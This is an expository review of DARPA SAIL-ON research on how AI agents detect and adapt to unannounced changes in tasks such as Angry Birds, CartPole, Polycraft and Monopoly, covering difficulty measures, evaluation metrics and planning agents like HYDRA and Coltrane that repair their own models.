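A change in gravity shows the limits of the approach. When Doctor and colleagues raised gravity from 9.8 to 250 meters per second squared, the count of states stayed the same, provided they divided the quantities in the same way. Their estimate of the share of action sequences that succeed fell only from 11.7% to 11.2%. Yet in earlier experiments, the same change had roughly halved the average performance of a deep Q-network, a reinforcement learner that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

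They also estimated sparsity by training about 1,400 networks on each version of the task and calculating the Gini index of the scores. This index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, was 0.092 under normal gravity and 0.097 under high gravity. But the index doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which Doctor and colleagues list among the properties of a good sparsity measure, so it would stay the same if a change to the task halved every network's score.

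A more complex environment can make a task easier. In one example from Doctor, Task and colleagues, adding a boulder to a maze introduces a new class of object, but the boulder may block a wrong path and leave the agent with fewer routes to search. They left open whether tasks in more complex domains are always more difficult or only so on average.

Complexity can also be measured through the agents themselves. *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems* (Pereyda and Holder, 2020) proposes adding up the complexities of the simplest agents able to reach each level of performance on a task. Doctor and colleagues illustrate this with deep Q-networks trained under one level of gravity and tested under another. Networks needed more layers to do well when gravity increased, and this need was weaker when gravity decreased. The measure reflects the change in gravity, but it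 requires training many agents first, and the result applies to one family of agents.

### Detection difficulty in Angry Birds

In the game Angry Birds, the player uses a slingshot to fire birds at pigs sheltering in structures of wood, ice and stone. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) studies objects that look normal but have a changed physical property, such as mass or bounciness. A player can notice such a change only by making the object move in a way that reveals it. For example, altered friction shows when a block slides but not when it falls.

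Their method works on one level of the game at a time. A program lists the objects that a bird can hit directly and predicts which other objects each hit would move. It then checks whether any of these movements would reveal the novelty. If a bird can hit N targets and n of them would reveal it, the share of uninformative targets is

M = (N − n)/N.

If no target is informative, the program simulates a shot at the target that would disturb the most relevant objects, updates the scene and calculates M again. It stops when at least one target is informative or the birds run out. The first measure, PID, is the sum of the M values divided by the number of birds. The second, BID, assumes that the player always takes the most informative shot, and is the number of shots wasted before detection divided by the number of birds. Both equal 1 if the player can never detect the novelty. The experiment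 used their average:

difficulty = ½ PID + ½ BID.

Suppose a level has four birds and ten reachable targets, none of which would reveal the novelty, so M is 1. After one shot, eight targets are reachable and two of them would reveal the novelty, so M is 0.75. PID is then 1.75/4, or about 0.44. If the best second shot reveals the novelty, the player has wasted one shot, and BID is 1/4. The difficulty is about 0.34.

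Pinto and colleagues tested the measure on 20 human volunteers, because no open-world agents for Angry Birds were publicly available. The volunteers practiced on 10 normal levels and then played 15 changed ones, once each. In some levels pigs fell more slowly, in others wood was four times as bouncy, and in the rest stone was five times as durable. The researchers had generated 100 levels for each change, sorted them into easy, medium and hard thirds, and picked test levels at random from each third.

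For all three changes, players detected the novelty most often in the easy levels and least often in the hard ones. Every player noticed the slow pigs in the easy levels, and nobody did in the hard levels. The number of shots players needed also followed the predictions, except that they detected the durable stone sooner in medium levels than in easy ones. Some players had kept shooting to confirm what they had already noticed.

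This is good evidence that the arrangement of objects affects detection. But the measure assumes a player who knows the normal physics perfectly and notices every revealing movement, so it gives a lower bound on difficulty. It also ignores the size of the change, so it would give the same result for a block with twice its normal mass as for one with three times.

*Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022) estimates how hard a novelty is to adapt to, rather than to detect, by comparing the solutions to a task before and after the novelty is introduced. On average, agents that could adapt passed less often as the predicted difficulty rose.

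### Why difficulty depends on the agent

Holder and colleagues report that there was no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance and no clear set of independent variables that determined it. They add that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities.

Some of these abilities are physical. As Doctor, Task and colleagues point out, a large rock in the path matters to a robot vacuum cleaner but not to a robot bulldozer. Others depend on the assumptions in the agent's software. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose developers had built its planning system in a simulator, where sensor readings changed only when something had really changed. In the ocean, noise also changed the readings, so the vehicle kept detecting discrepancies and making new plans, which could cause it to freeze or drift off course. The developers fixed this by treating readings within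 certain bounds as equivalent. The same water would have been much easier for a vehicle designed to allow for noise from the start.

Which of two novelties is harder can depend on the agent. Suppose the crafting game gives every object a new color. An agent that works from screenshots may fail, while one that reads symbolic facts is unaffected. If the game renames every object instead, the second agent may fail while the first is unaffected. Researchers could average difficulty over many agents, but the resulting ranking would depend on which agents they included.

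No one seems to have directly tested Langley's hypothesis that agents recover more easily from changes to structures than from changes to processes. Pinto and colleagues changed only structures and measured detection, not recovery. The CartPole experiments changed gravity, which is part of a process, but did not compare it with a structural change. Molineaux and colleagues leave to future research the question of which types of novelty are hard for which agents.

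Comparing agents' average scores on the eight types would not answer the question either, because some novelties, such as the push budget, change both a structure and a process. Scores could also differ between two types because one team made larger changes than another. A fair test would need to use changes of similar size and vary the situations in which agents encounter them, since the slow pigs went from obvious to undetectable without any change in the novelty itself.

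## How SAIL-ON tested its agents

Nobody could calculate in advance how hard a novelty would be, so SAIL-ON measured agents by experiment. An agent worked on a familiar task until the evaluators changed the task without warning. For comparison, a baseline agent with no mechanism for handling novelty faced the same change.

### The domains

Holder and colleagues list five interactive domains, in which the agent has a goal and its actions affect what happens next:

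- **Angry Birds:** the agent fires birds at pigs and tries to finish each level with the highest possible score.
- **CartPole:** it keeps a pole upright on a cart, in a three-dimensional version where it can push the cart in four directions.
- **Polycraft:** it gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick.
- **Monopoly:** it tries to bankrupt three opponents.
- **ViZDoom:** in this version of the shooting game Doom, it moves among obstacles and shoots enemies.

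*NovelCraft* (2022), which describes a dataset of Polycraft scenes, reports that the plan for the pogo-stick task takes roughly 60 actions, counting a move of any distance as one. If some trees stop producing rubber, the agent has to change several steps of that plan, for example by chopping those trees for wood and tapping others.

Polycraft also had a navigation task, in which the agent picks up an object in one room of a four-room arena and carries it to a target in another. Goss and colleagues trained networks on 618 versions of this arena, which differed in their passages and wall colors, and tested them on versions drawn from 382 others. The networks succeeded about 94% of the time. They generalized well, but this isn't evidence of open-world ability, because the training versions varied in the same ways as the test versions.

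The perceptual domains included recognizing images and recognizing human activities in video. In these domains, the agent received feedback on its answers but couldn't act on the scene, for example by walking around an unfamiliar object or pushing it to see what happened.

According to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, the agent received images or videos in small batches and had to give each one a probability for every known class, plus one for "unknown". It also had to estimate the probability that the world had changed. The agent could reorganize its internal model in any way, but all new classes shared the single "unknown" label, so an agent that had learned to tell two new animals apart could not report the distinction.

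Polycraft's interface gives agents more vocabulary. An agent can request a list of all available recipes. If the list is up to date, an agent that checks it before crafting sticks will see that they now take three planks.

### How the Monopoly generator changes the game

Kejriwal and Thomas built GNOME, the Monopoly simulator and novelty generator. It supports hundreds of novelties, which evaluators can combine. The evaluations Kejriwal and Thomas describe used a library of about 45 to 50. Some novelties are secret, but a public demonstration in 2020 showed three kinds of novelty.

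The first adds dice. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next, which takes a roll of two. With three dice, the lowest roll is three, so a player can no longer land on both of these expensive properties in consecutive moves. Railroads are ten squares apart, and the chance of rolling ten rises from 8.3% to 12.5%. An agent that notices the change should value some color groups less and railroads more.

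The second kind gives every property outside one group the same color. Completing the large group would take most of the board, so the unchanged group is the only practical monopoly. In the demonstration, this sometimes produced a game that never ended. When Park Place and Boardwalk were the unchanged group and two players owned one each, neither would sell, and the $200 they collected on each lap kept them solvent.

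The third kind stretches a square over several positions. If each of the two tax squares becomes five positions long, a player may pay tax several times per lap and should keep more cash. If a property is stretched instead, its owner collects rent more often, so it is worth buying at a high price.

*Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (Baker, 2020) mentions other rule changes, such as letting players build houses without a monopoly, ending the game after 100 turns, or rewarding teamwork. A novelty can also vary from game to game. The generator might pick three, four or five dice at random before each game, so an agent that had simply replaced "two dice" with "three dice" would soon be wrong again.

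Most of these changes can be described in Monopoly's existing vocabulary of dice, colors, squares and rents. But Kejriwal and Thomas also suggest adding a new kind of building besides houses and hotels, which would require a new term.

### One trial

The evaluators divided each task into instances, such as one level of Angry Birds or one game of Monopoly. The agent first trained on ordinary instances and saved its model. Each trial then began with more ordinary instances, which showed how well the agent normally performed.

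At some point the novelty appears, and it stays until the end of the trial. In Kejriwal and Thomas's example of a 40-game tournament, the first nine games are ordinary and games 10 to 40 contain the novelty. Nobody tells the agent when the change happens or how many games remain, and it can't go offline to retrain. It has to keep playing, signal when it is confident that something has changed, and improve its play if it can.

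After each trial, the agent returns to its saved model so that it doesn't start the next one having already practiced with the novelty. Evaluators repeat the trial many times because luck affects the results, especially in a dice game. Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (2022), ran 50 trials for each of 18 changes to Angry Birds. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones, for a total of about 100,000 levels per agent.

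Some trials did announce the change. In the perceptual domains, the evaluators called this the "red light" condition and told the agent which image or video was the first after the change. The CartPole and ViZDoom generator from WSU (Washington State University) can also announce the change, with five settings for how much of a hint the agent gets. These trials help show why an agent fails. An agent that does well only when told about the change can adapt but has trouble detecting the change, while one that does badly in both conditions has trouble adapting.

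### Why evaluators and agent builders worked apart

If a designer knows that the trader in the crafting game will start to keep its distance, the designer can add a rule for distant traders, and the agent's high score will reflect the designer's foresight. DARPA had criticized earlier experiments for allowing this, and Holder and colleagues add that such experiments often produce applications that fail in real use.

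SAIL-ON's firewall hid the test novelties from the agent teams, and testing in several domains made it harder to succeed with tricks specific to one game. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types in the novelty hierarchy across three domains, plus a separate military domain.

The separation could not be complete, because an agent has to connect to the simulator. DARPA expected the two sides to agree on a software interface and share evaluation results. Teams also had sample novelties to practice on. Kejriwal and Thomas acknowledge that "an element of good faith is always necessary", since an agent could look for traces of the novelty in the format of its data rather than in the game itself. They expected teams not to exploit such cues.

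Giving agent teams too little information can also spoil a test. Boult and colleagues misjudged what the "interaction" level meant in their CartPole experiment. They later suspected that it meant balls affecting one another, which fits the sample WSU published for that level, in which objects attract each other. An agent team needs to know what a category means to build a sensible detector, and that is different from knowing the answers.

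### Measuring detection

SAIL-ON used three metrics for detection and five for performance, or "reaction". All eight work in any domain, given a suitable score for the task, such as the share of Monopoly games won.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| CDT (correctly detected trials) | Share of trials in which the agent reports a change only after it has happened |
| FN-CDT (false negatives in those trials) | Average number of changed instances that pass before the report |
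| FP (false positives) | Share of trials with at least one report before the change |
| ONRP (overall novelty reaction performance) | NRP over all instances after the change |
| INRP (initial novelty reaction performance) | NRP over the first 10% of those instances |
| OPTI (overall performance task improvement) | PTI over all instances after the change |
| IPTI (initial performance task improvement) | PTI over the first 10% |
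| APTI (asymptotic performance task improvement) | PTI over the last 10% |

Lower is better for FN-CDT and FP, and higher is better for the rest.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of instances that the agent correctly labels as normal or changed, would be misleading here. In one of Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds cases, an agent was 93% accurate but raised a false alarm in 16% of trials. In another pair of cases, an agent with 16% accuracy never detected the change, while one with 14% accuracy detected it correctly in 54% of trials. The second agent mislabeled many levels before it detected the change.

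FN-CDT can also mislead when read without CDT, because it ignores the trials an agent misses. In a set of ten trials, two of them easy, one agent might detect only the easy changes, after one instance each, and get an FN-CDT of 1. Another might do equally well on those two and detect the other eight after 20 instances each. Its FN-CDT would be 16.2, although it is the better detector.

Pinto and colleagues describe their versions of CDT and FN-CDT as independent of the number of ordinary instances. This isn't quite right for an agent that occasionally raises false alarms at random, because longer warm-ups make such an agent look worse. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% per instance, about 10% of trials with 10 ordinary instances will contain one, compared with about 18% of trials with 20.

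The metrics also depend on agents not knowing when the change will come. If an agent knew that every trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels, it could ignore the game and report a change on level 21. It would get a perfect CDT with no false positives, and if every number from 10 to 20 were equally likely, it would be only five levels late on average. Only one real agent was faster in the eight cases for which Pinto and colleagues list a detection time. Trials with no change would expose this strategy.

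### Measuring performance

The five performance metrics come from two formulas. Let α be the agent being tested, β the baseline, and P their average score before or after the change. Then

NRP = P(α, after) / P(β, before)

PTI = P(α, after) / (P(α, after) + P(β, after)).

NRP compares the agent's performance with the baseline's performance in the ordinary world, so a value of 1 means that the agent matches that earlier performance. PTI compares the agent and the baseline after the change, so a value of 0.5 means that they do equally well and a higher value means that the agent does better.

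Here is an invented example. A baseline wins 0.80 of its games before the change and 0.30 after it, and the agent wins 0.60 after it. NRP is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, and PTI is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or 0.67. The agent has reached three quarters of the old standard and wins twice as often as the baseline. The other rows below, also invented, change some of the scores:

| Case | Baseline before | Baseline after | Agent after | NRP | PTI |
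|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The baseline copes equally well | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Both nearly always lose | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| The change makes winning easier | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.50 |

NRP is the same in the first two rows, although in the second the agent does no better than a program that can't adapt. In the last row, NRP rises above 1 for an agent that may not have adapted to the change. PTI corrects for this, but it doesn't show how badly both agents are doing in the third row.

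Pinto and colleagues saw a similar split between the two measures in Angry Birds. On a change that made the levels much harder, one agent got only 0.12 on a version of NRP where 0.5 means matching the baseline's score before the change. Over the last ten levels, it got 0.74 on the equivalent of APTI, because it did far better than the baseline even though high scores were no longer possible.

Neither formula includes the agent's score before the change. In the original example, the agent might have fallen from 0.95 to 0.60, or it might have scored 0.60 all along. Holder and colleagues call the second agent "robust", since its method doesn't depend on what changed. Both agents may be equally useful to someone who needs the task done, but you need the scores over time to tell an agent that recovers from one the change never affected.

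This is why the initial and final metrics are separate. Suppose the agent wins 0.30 of its games in the first half of the changed period and 0.90 in the second half, while the baseline stays at 0.30. The agent's overall average is 0.60, but its IPTI is 0.50 and its APTI is 0.75, so it has clearly improved. An agent that won 0.60 throughout would have the same average but score 0.67 on both metrics. Measuring shorter periods also makes the results noisier. In a tournament with 31 changed games, the first 10% is about three games, and a few lucky rolls can decide all of them.

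The choice of baseline also matters. Angry Birds had no clear best agent, so Pinto and colleagues averaged the performance of three entrants from an annual competition. In Monopoly, Kejriwal and Thomas found that one rule-based agent's average performance could fall when a second copy joined the game, so even the ordinary score depends on which other agents are playing.

Published scores also depend on which version of a formula was used. To calculate NRP, Pinto and colleagues divided the agent's score by the sum of the agent's and baseline's scores, which would turn the 0.75 in the example into 0.43. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* defines APTI as the ratio of the agent's score to the baseline's. If the example's scores held at the end of the trial, that version would give 2 instead of 0.67.

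### The dispute over hidden tests

A novelty is no longer unanticipated once a team has seen it, so secrecy keeps agent builders from preparing for the test. It also keeps outsiders from checking the test. A reader who sees a PTI of 0.67 can't tell whether the novelty was a new color or a new way to win, or whether the evaluators labeled its difficulty sensibly or made a mistake in the code. Holder and colleagues accept that hiding the novelties makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify, but they consider it essential for building open-world agents.

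That reply justifies secrecy before a test better than secrecy afterwards. If a team submits a fixed version of its agent, publishing the novelties later can't improve the score that version has already earned, and reviewers could then run the same agent on the same changes. But new agents could train on the published novelties, so the evaluators would have to invent replacements for the next evaluation. Because the library has only about 50 novelties, replacing the published ones would be a substantial burden.

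As a compromise, Kejriwal and Thomas kept the evaluation generator secret but occasionally gave the agent teams small sets of novelties that had already been used. This helped the teams improve before they faced the remaining novelties, but it also gave them a better idea of what the evaluators were likely to invent. The independent government checks that DARPA planned are a useful safeguard, but readers still have to trust people who have access that readers lack. Publishing the used novelties together with the tested versions of the agents would be a stronger check.

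### What researchers can now use

DARPA's call encouraged open-source releases, and several teams provided them. Kejriwal and Thomas published the Monopoly simulator, its rule-based players and a sample novelty generator. Goss and colleagues released the Polycraft platform and the software that runs its tournaments, so other researchers can connect their own agents. For the vision tests, DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client’s documentation!* describes an open-source program that connects an agent to an evaluation server and runs the test procedures.

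WSU's release covers CartPole and ViZDoom. It includes "mock" novelties at three levels of difficulty, and users can edit the code to add their own. The CartPole samples include a cart with a different mass, objects that can't move, and stationary blocks that keep appearing. These releases let an outside team repeat the procedure and compare new agents under the same rules. But to reproduce an official score, the team would also need the novelties from that evaluation, which neither WSU's mock set nor the public Monopoly generator can replace.

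## Agents that repair their own planning models

Several SAIL-ON teams built agents that respond to a change by repairing their planning models. Such an agent compares the model's predictions with what happened, edits the part that seems wrong, and plans again. This can be very fast. If breaking a tree starts yielding four logs instead of two, the agent can correct one operator after a single tree and keep everything else it knows about the game. But the agent has to be able to make the right edit, and the four systems below differ considerably in which edits they can make.

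### A Monopoly agent with replaceable values

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe a Monopoly agent that looks only one move ahead. They reasoned that a single dice roll, card or decision by an opponent can ruin a longer plan. The evaluators also allowed only three hours per game, which seemed too little for simulating many possible games before every move. The agent instead works out the state s that each legal move leads to and gives it a value:

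V(s) = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly potential.

Assets are the agent's unmortgaged properties. Short-term rent is what the agent expects to collect over the next five turns minus what it expects to pay, given each player's chances of landing on each property. Long-term rent is the same difference over five laps of the board, assuming players are equally likely to land on every property. Monopoly potential estimates the rent the agent could charge if it completed and developed its most promising color set. The agent halves this estimate for each property it still lacks, so owning one property out of three counts for a quarter of the potential rent. Before comparing values, the agent discards moves that would leave it too little cash to cover a bad card or the highest rent it might owe in the next round.

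The agent has a current value for each rent, price and color in this formula. It reads many of these values from the game state and infers others from the results of its actions, such as the amount it receives for selling a property. When a value differs from the expected one, the agent detects a change and replaces the old value with the new one, so it doesn't need to search for a repair.

Loaded dice take longer because the agent has to estimate probabilities. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to combine prior expectations with observed counts. Suppose it starts out assuming a die is fair, with as much weight as 60 earlier rolls, 10 for each face. If 30 of the next 60 rolls are sixes, its estimate for a six rises from 1/6 to (10 + 30)/(60 + 60), or 1/3. The agent then recalculates everyone's chances of landing on each property.

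Independent evaluators tested the agent on hidden novelties, in trials of 100 games against three baseline players. The results cover class novelties (CN), such as new kinds of property or action; attribute novelties (AN), such as different rents or mortgage rates; and representation novelties (RN), such as properties that change position or color set. The evaluators divided each kind into easy, medium and hard.

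| Novelties | Trials with correct detection | Games won | Games won by the best competing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| CN-easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| CN-medium | 47% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| CN-hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| AN-easy | 90% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| AN-medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| AN-hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| RN-easy | 52% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| RN-medium | 32% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
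| RN-hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

In the RN-hard trials, the agent correctly detected only 32% of the novelties but won 81.6% of its games, more than it won in ordinary Monopoly. This is probably because its formula takes positions and colors from the current state, so it can value a rearranged board sensibly without reporting a novelty. The baseline players may also have coped badly with the new board.

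The pattern is reversed for CN-hard, where the agent detected 48% of the novelties but won 28.9% of its games, not much more than the 25% that four equal players would each win. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't explain the failure, and the evaluators had not told them what the novelties were. One possibility is a new kind of action or property whose benefit appears in none of the four terms, so the agent could notice it but not value it.

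The only changes the agent could express were new values. Even some of that flexibility came from the halving rule, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues chose partly because they expected novelties to change the number of properties in a color set.

### OpenMIND

OpenMIND, the agent that Musliner and colleagues presented in 2021, starts with ordinary planning operators and an existing planner, Metric-FF, which can handle numerical quantities such as costs. It treats four events as signs that its model may be wrong: the planner finds no plan, an action in a plan fails, an item of an unknown class appears, or a known item has an unknown feature.

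OpenMIND responds by generating novelty hypotheses, general explanations of what might have changed. One such hypothesis is that items of an unfamiliar class are useful tools for some action. The agent connects each hypothesis to claims it can test, for example that an operator will work, that one operator costs less than another, or that the planner can now find a plan where there was none.

In one Polycraft novelty, using an axe lowers the action cost of breaking trees. An agent that already has an axe can test a version of the "break" operator that uses it, find that the cost is lower, and prefer that version from then on. An agent that has only a recipe for an axe should ignore the novelty, because making the axe adds more cost than using it can save in a game. A planner that knows the action costs can work this out itself.

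Several of OpenMIND's other responses need very little understanding of the change:

- **Avoid an object.** If breaking block 27 keeps failing, the agent stops trying to break block 27.
- **Transform the input.** If recipes don't work as they appear, it tries rotating them.
- **Remove the novelty.** If fences have appeared and the usual plan fails, it breaks the fences.
- **Do anything.** If an Angry Birds level contains no visible pigs but hasn't ended, it shoots at something.

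Musliner and colleagues concluded that even some random behavior would get the agent past certain obstacles without any detection or diagnosis.

OpenMIND faced hidden novelties in several domains after its designers had seen very few examples. Musliner and colleagues report generally better results at month 18 than at month 12. They also report a problem with measuring detection. When they removed a partly random detector from their Angry Birds agent, false alarms fell, but so did the share of trials with a correct detection. This can happen because most of the trials contained a novelty, so a random alarm had a good chance of coming after it. If an agent ignored the game and raised an alarm with a 1% chance in each instance, then in a trial with 10 ordinary instances followed by 100 changed ones, its first alarm would have a 57% chance of coming after the change and counting as a correct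 detection.

The 2021 system could narrow or widen the set of objects it used a known action on, and it could add a new class of object if the simulator supplied the name. It couldn't revise its model of what an action does. Musliner and colleagues list this as future work, giving the example of a block that yields more than one log when broken. The burning crafting table would pose a different problem, since avoiding it would leave the agent with nowhere to craft. Removing the novelty is the right idea, but it requires an operator that puts out fires.

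### HYDRA's model and its monitors

Researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University developed HYDRA, which can make the repair that OpenMIND lacked, at least for some actions. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) applied HYDRA to three-dimensional CartPole, Angry Birds and the pogo-stick task. Its models are written in PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that also describes changes the agent doesn't cause. PDDL+ represents these as processes, which change quantities continuously, such as a bird's position in flight, and events, which happen at one moment, such as the bird hitting a block. HYDRA can therefore simulate a whole plan and predict the state of the world at each step.

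Its main signal is the mismatch between these predictions and its observations. For a plan with n recorded states, the inconsistency score is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ ‖observed stateᵢ − predicted stateᵢ‖,

where the double bars stand for distance and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later states less weight. Small sensing and rounding errors build up during an episode, and without γ they could dominate the score. If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA starts to look for a repair.

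Mohan and colleagues adapted the score to each domain and set its threshold by hand. In CartPole, where the model is accurate, the threshold is 0.009. The Angry Birds model is much rougher, so HYDRA repairs it only when the score exceeds 10. That score adds 50 for each pig whose fate differs from the prediction, plus the error in the bird's maximum height. In the pogo-stick task, HYDRA mostly compares the numbers of objects and ignores differences of up to two.

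Two other monitors catch changes that this score may miss. One looks for unknown objects. It labeled a new orange bird in Angry Birds as a red bird, but the agent could still play the level. The other, also in Angry Birds, uses a neural network to predict the reward for each shot and measures the error. Mohan and colleagues calculated how often a shot from a changed level produced a larger error than one from an ordinary level. The figure was 91% when gravity stopped acting on the birds, but only 53% when a storm blew them off course, where guessing would give 50%.

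### One repair in CartPole

One experiment raised the cart's mass from 1 to 10, so the old model no longer matched the cart's motion. Under the two-dimensional CartPole equations, if everything starts at rest with the pole upright, the old model predicts that a push of 10 will give the cart a velocity of 0.195 after one step, but the heavier cart reaches only 0.020.

HYDRA tries to reduce such mismatches by adding or subtracting fixed amounts from the values in its model. For the cart's mass, the amount is 1. After each edit, it simulates the same plan again and recalculates the score. The table does this for a single push:

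| Cart mass in the model | Predicted velocity | Difference from the observed 0.020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0 |

HYDRA applies the same principle to the cart's positions and the pole's angles over an episode. In the repair that Mohan and colleagues report, it added 9.0 to the cart's mass and changed no other values. This reduced the inconsistency to 0.0067561, below the threshold of 0.009, so the search stopped.

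One push would not have been enough to identify the cause. In the same equations, an ordinary cart with a push of 1 instead of 10 reaches a velocity of 0.0195, which is almost as good a match. The predictions from the two explanations differ when the pole leans, because a leaning pole moves a light cart more than a heavy one. An agent that chose the wrong explanation might still balance the pole quite well, since both give nearly the same prediction for each push. It would have more trouble if somebody later replaced the motor.

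HYDRA's CartPole model has 14 adjustable values, each of which can go up or down. About 36 million models are nine steps away from the original, but only 28 of them change a single value. HYDRA's general search can combine changes to several values, and it favors short repairs with low inconsistency scores. A "focused" version changes only one value, repeating the same step. The general search took 19 seconds to repair the cart's mass, and the focused version took 1.34 seconds on average.

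Focused repair assumes that a change has a single cause. Mohan and colleagues borrow this assumption from fault diagnosis, where two independent parts rarely fail at once. It is less convincing for novelties, because a novelty can change several parameters together. For example, a new owner might lower a property's price and raise its rent on the same day.

### HYDRA's results

Mohan and colleagues ran 10 trials of 30 episodes each and made the cart heavier after the seventh episode. They compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with two deep Q-networks, one of which kept learning after the change. The planning agents fell to about 40% of the maximum score and the networks to about 20%. HYDRA returned to nearly full performance in as few as 6 episodes, while the learning network needed 300 episodes to reach about 40%.

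When the force of each push doubled to 20, the planning agents' scores fell by 80 to 90%. By contrast, Boult and colleagues' one-step CartPole agent kept its score over a wide range of push forces because it only had to choose the better direction. HYDRA plans up to 200 steps at a time, so it probably depends more on predicting accurately how far each push will move the cart. It recovered within a couple of episodes by estimating the doubled force at 20 or 21. When the force quadrupled, HYDRA sometimes made a wrong repair after one episode and corrected it after later ones.

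Raising gravity from 9.81 to 20 did not significantly reduce performance, and HYDRA did not attempt a repair. At 80, no agent could have controlled the pole, but HYDRA kept searching for a repair that would help.

In Angry Birds, Mohan and colleagues increased gravity, which made the birds fall short. HYDRA recovered by episode 28, which was 21 episodes after the change, although the recovery time varied widely across five trials. In the pogo-stick task, breaking a tree produced two, three or five times the usual number of logs. HYDRA corrected its estimate of the yield after the first episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 because it needed fewer actions.

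HYDRA can also change the order of its tasks without editing its model. In Angry Birds, it normally aims first at the pig it can hit with the lowest shot. In one novelty, hitting the lower pig collapsed a platform, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig. HYDRA moves a failing task to the end of its list, so it began to shoot the other pig first. It then won about half its games, whereas a version without this strategy won none. The level had two pigs and only two birds, so missed shots caused many of the remaining losses.

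These are good results for fast recovery, but they don't show how often HYDRA would succeed on a hidden set of novelties. The novelties tested were public, and for the repair experiments Mohan and colleagues chose ones they expected HYDRA to handle.

HYDRA could represent new values, including new quantities in the effects of known actions, such as a corrected log yield. It could not have represented a log that stays on the ground instead of entering the inventory, because that requires a different effect, not just a different quantity. Mohan and colleagues leave adding and removing preconditions and effects to future work, along with learning models of new objects.

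### Coltrane

*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can change the structure of a model as well as its values. The method makes small changes to programs, written in a traditional programming language, that define how the domain moves from one state to the next. Loyall and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier version and show how its parts fit together.

In that version, Coltrane's model is a hierarchy of probabilistic programs, whose outputs involve chance. For a die, one program chooses the type of die, another chooses the probability of each face, and a third produces the rolls. Coltrane keeps a few hypotheses for each part of the model and uses Bayes' rule to adjust its confidence in them as it observes the game.

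Bayes' rule can rank the hypotheses Coltrane already has, but it can't show that all of them are wrong. Coltrane therefore uses statistical tests to check for this. For example, the probability that a fair die shows a one or a two at least 30 times in 40 rolls is less than one in a million.

When no hypothesis fits, Coltrane writes new ones, a process called program synthesis. Many synthesis methods search a whole language for the best program, but Coltrane starts from the failed hypothesis and makes small edits in response to the evidence. It favors minor changes, following the Occam's razor principle that simpler explanations should come first. Loyall and colleagues, like Langley, expect most novelties to be fairly small changes.

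Suppose a player lands on Boardwalk and its purchase price has doubled. The change might affect only Boardwalk, both blue properties, that side of the board, or every property. It might also cover only purchase prices, purchase prices and rents, or all amounts of money. Combining these possibilities gives 12 hypotheses. If the next player finds Park Place at its usual price, only the three hypotheses limited to Boardwalk remain. If somebody then pays the usual rent on Boardwalk, that rules out the two that include rents, so only the purchase price has changed. Coltrane could keep playing with the hypotheses it had until these two ordinary observations settled the matter.

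Changes to the board are harder to identify. Loyall and colleagues didn't let Coltrane survey the board, so it had to detect changes when a player landed on a square that didn't match the dice roll. The cause could be an added square, a removed square or two swapped squares, and Coltrane sometimes kept thousands of hypotheses at once.

In Polycraft, the programs describe the preconditions and effects of actions. Coltrane can edit an effect or split an action into cases, for example by creating a separate "break" action for an agent that holds an axe. These edits change what an action does and when it works, which neither HYDRA nor the 2021 OpenMIND could do in general.

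### How Coltrane plans with the new model

Coltrane chooses its actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. The search selects a promising position in the tree, adds a possible next move, and plays on from there with a simple policy, often random moves. It then uses the outcome to update its estimates for all the moves that led there. After many repetitions, the moves that tend to lead to good outcomes have higher estimates.

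Coltrane simulates games using its own model, so a repair to the model immediately changes the futures Coltrane considers. The repair also changes which moves its search heuristics favor. One heuristic favors color groups with a high ratio of rent to price. If the red properties fall to a quarter of their original price and their rents rise tenfold, the ratio becomes 40 times as high, and the search automatically starts to favor trades for red properties.

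Complete Monopoly games take a long time to simulate, and random play makes their results uninformative. Coltrane stops each simulation after 100 game actions and looks up each player's expected cash flow in a table. It recalculates the table when the board or its model changes.

### Coltrane's results

Loyall and colleagues first tested Coltrane on 11 Monopoly novelties they chose to cover what it could detect and reason about. For each novelty, Coltrane played 100 games with detection on and 100 with it off. It won 545 of 1,100 games with detection and 484 of 1,100 without, a statistically significant gain.

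Most of the gain came from two novelties. Wins rose from 43 to 64 when the red properties were cheap, and from 39 to 61 when Boardwalk took up ten squares. On the other nine novelties, Coltrane won 402 of 900 games without detection and 420 with it. Repair seems to help a lot when a change creates a much better strategy, but very little when the old one still works.

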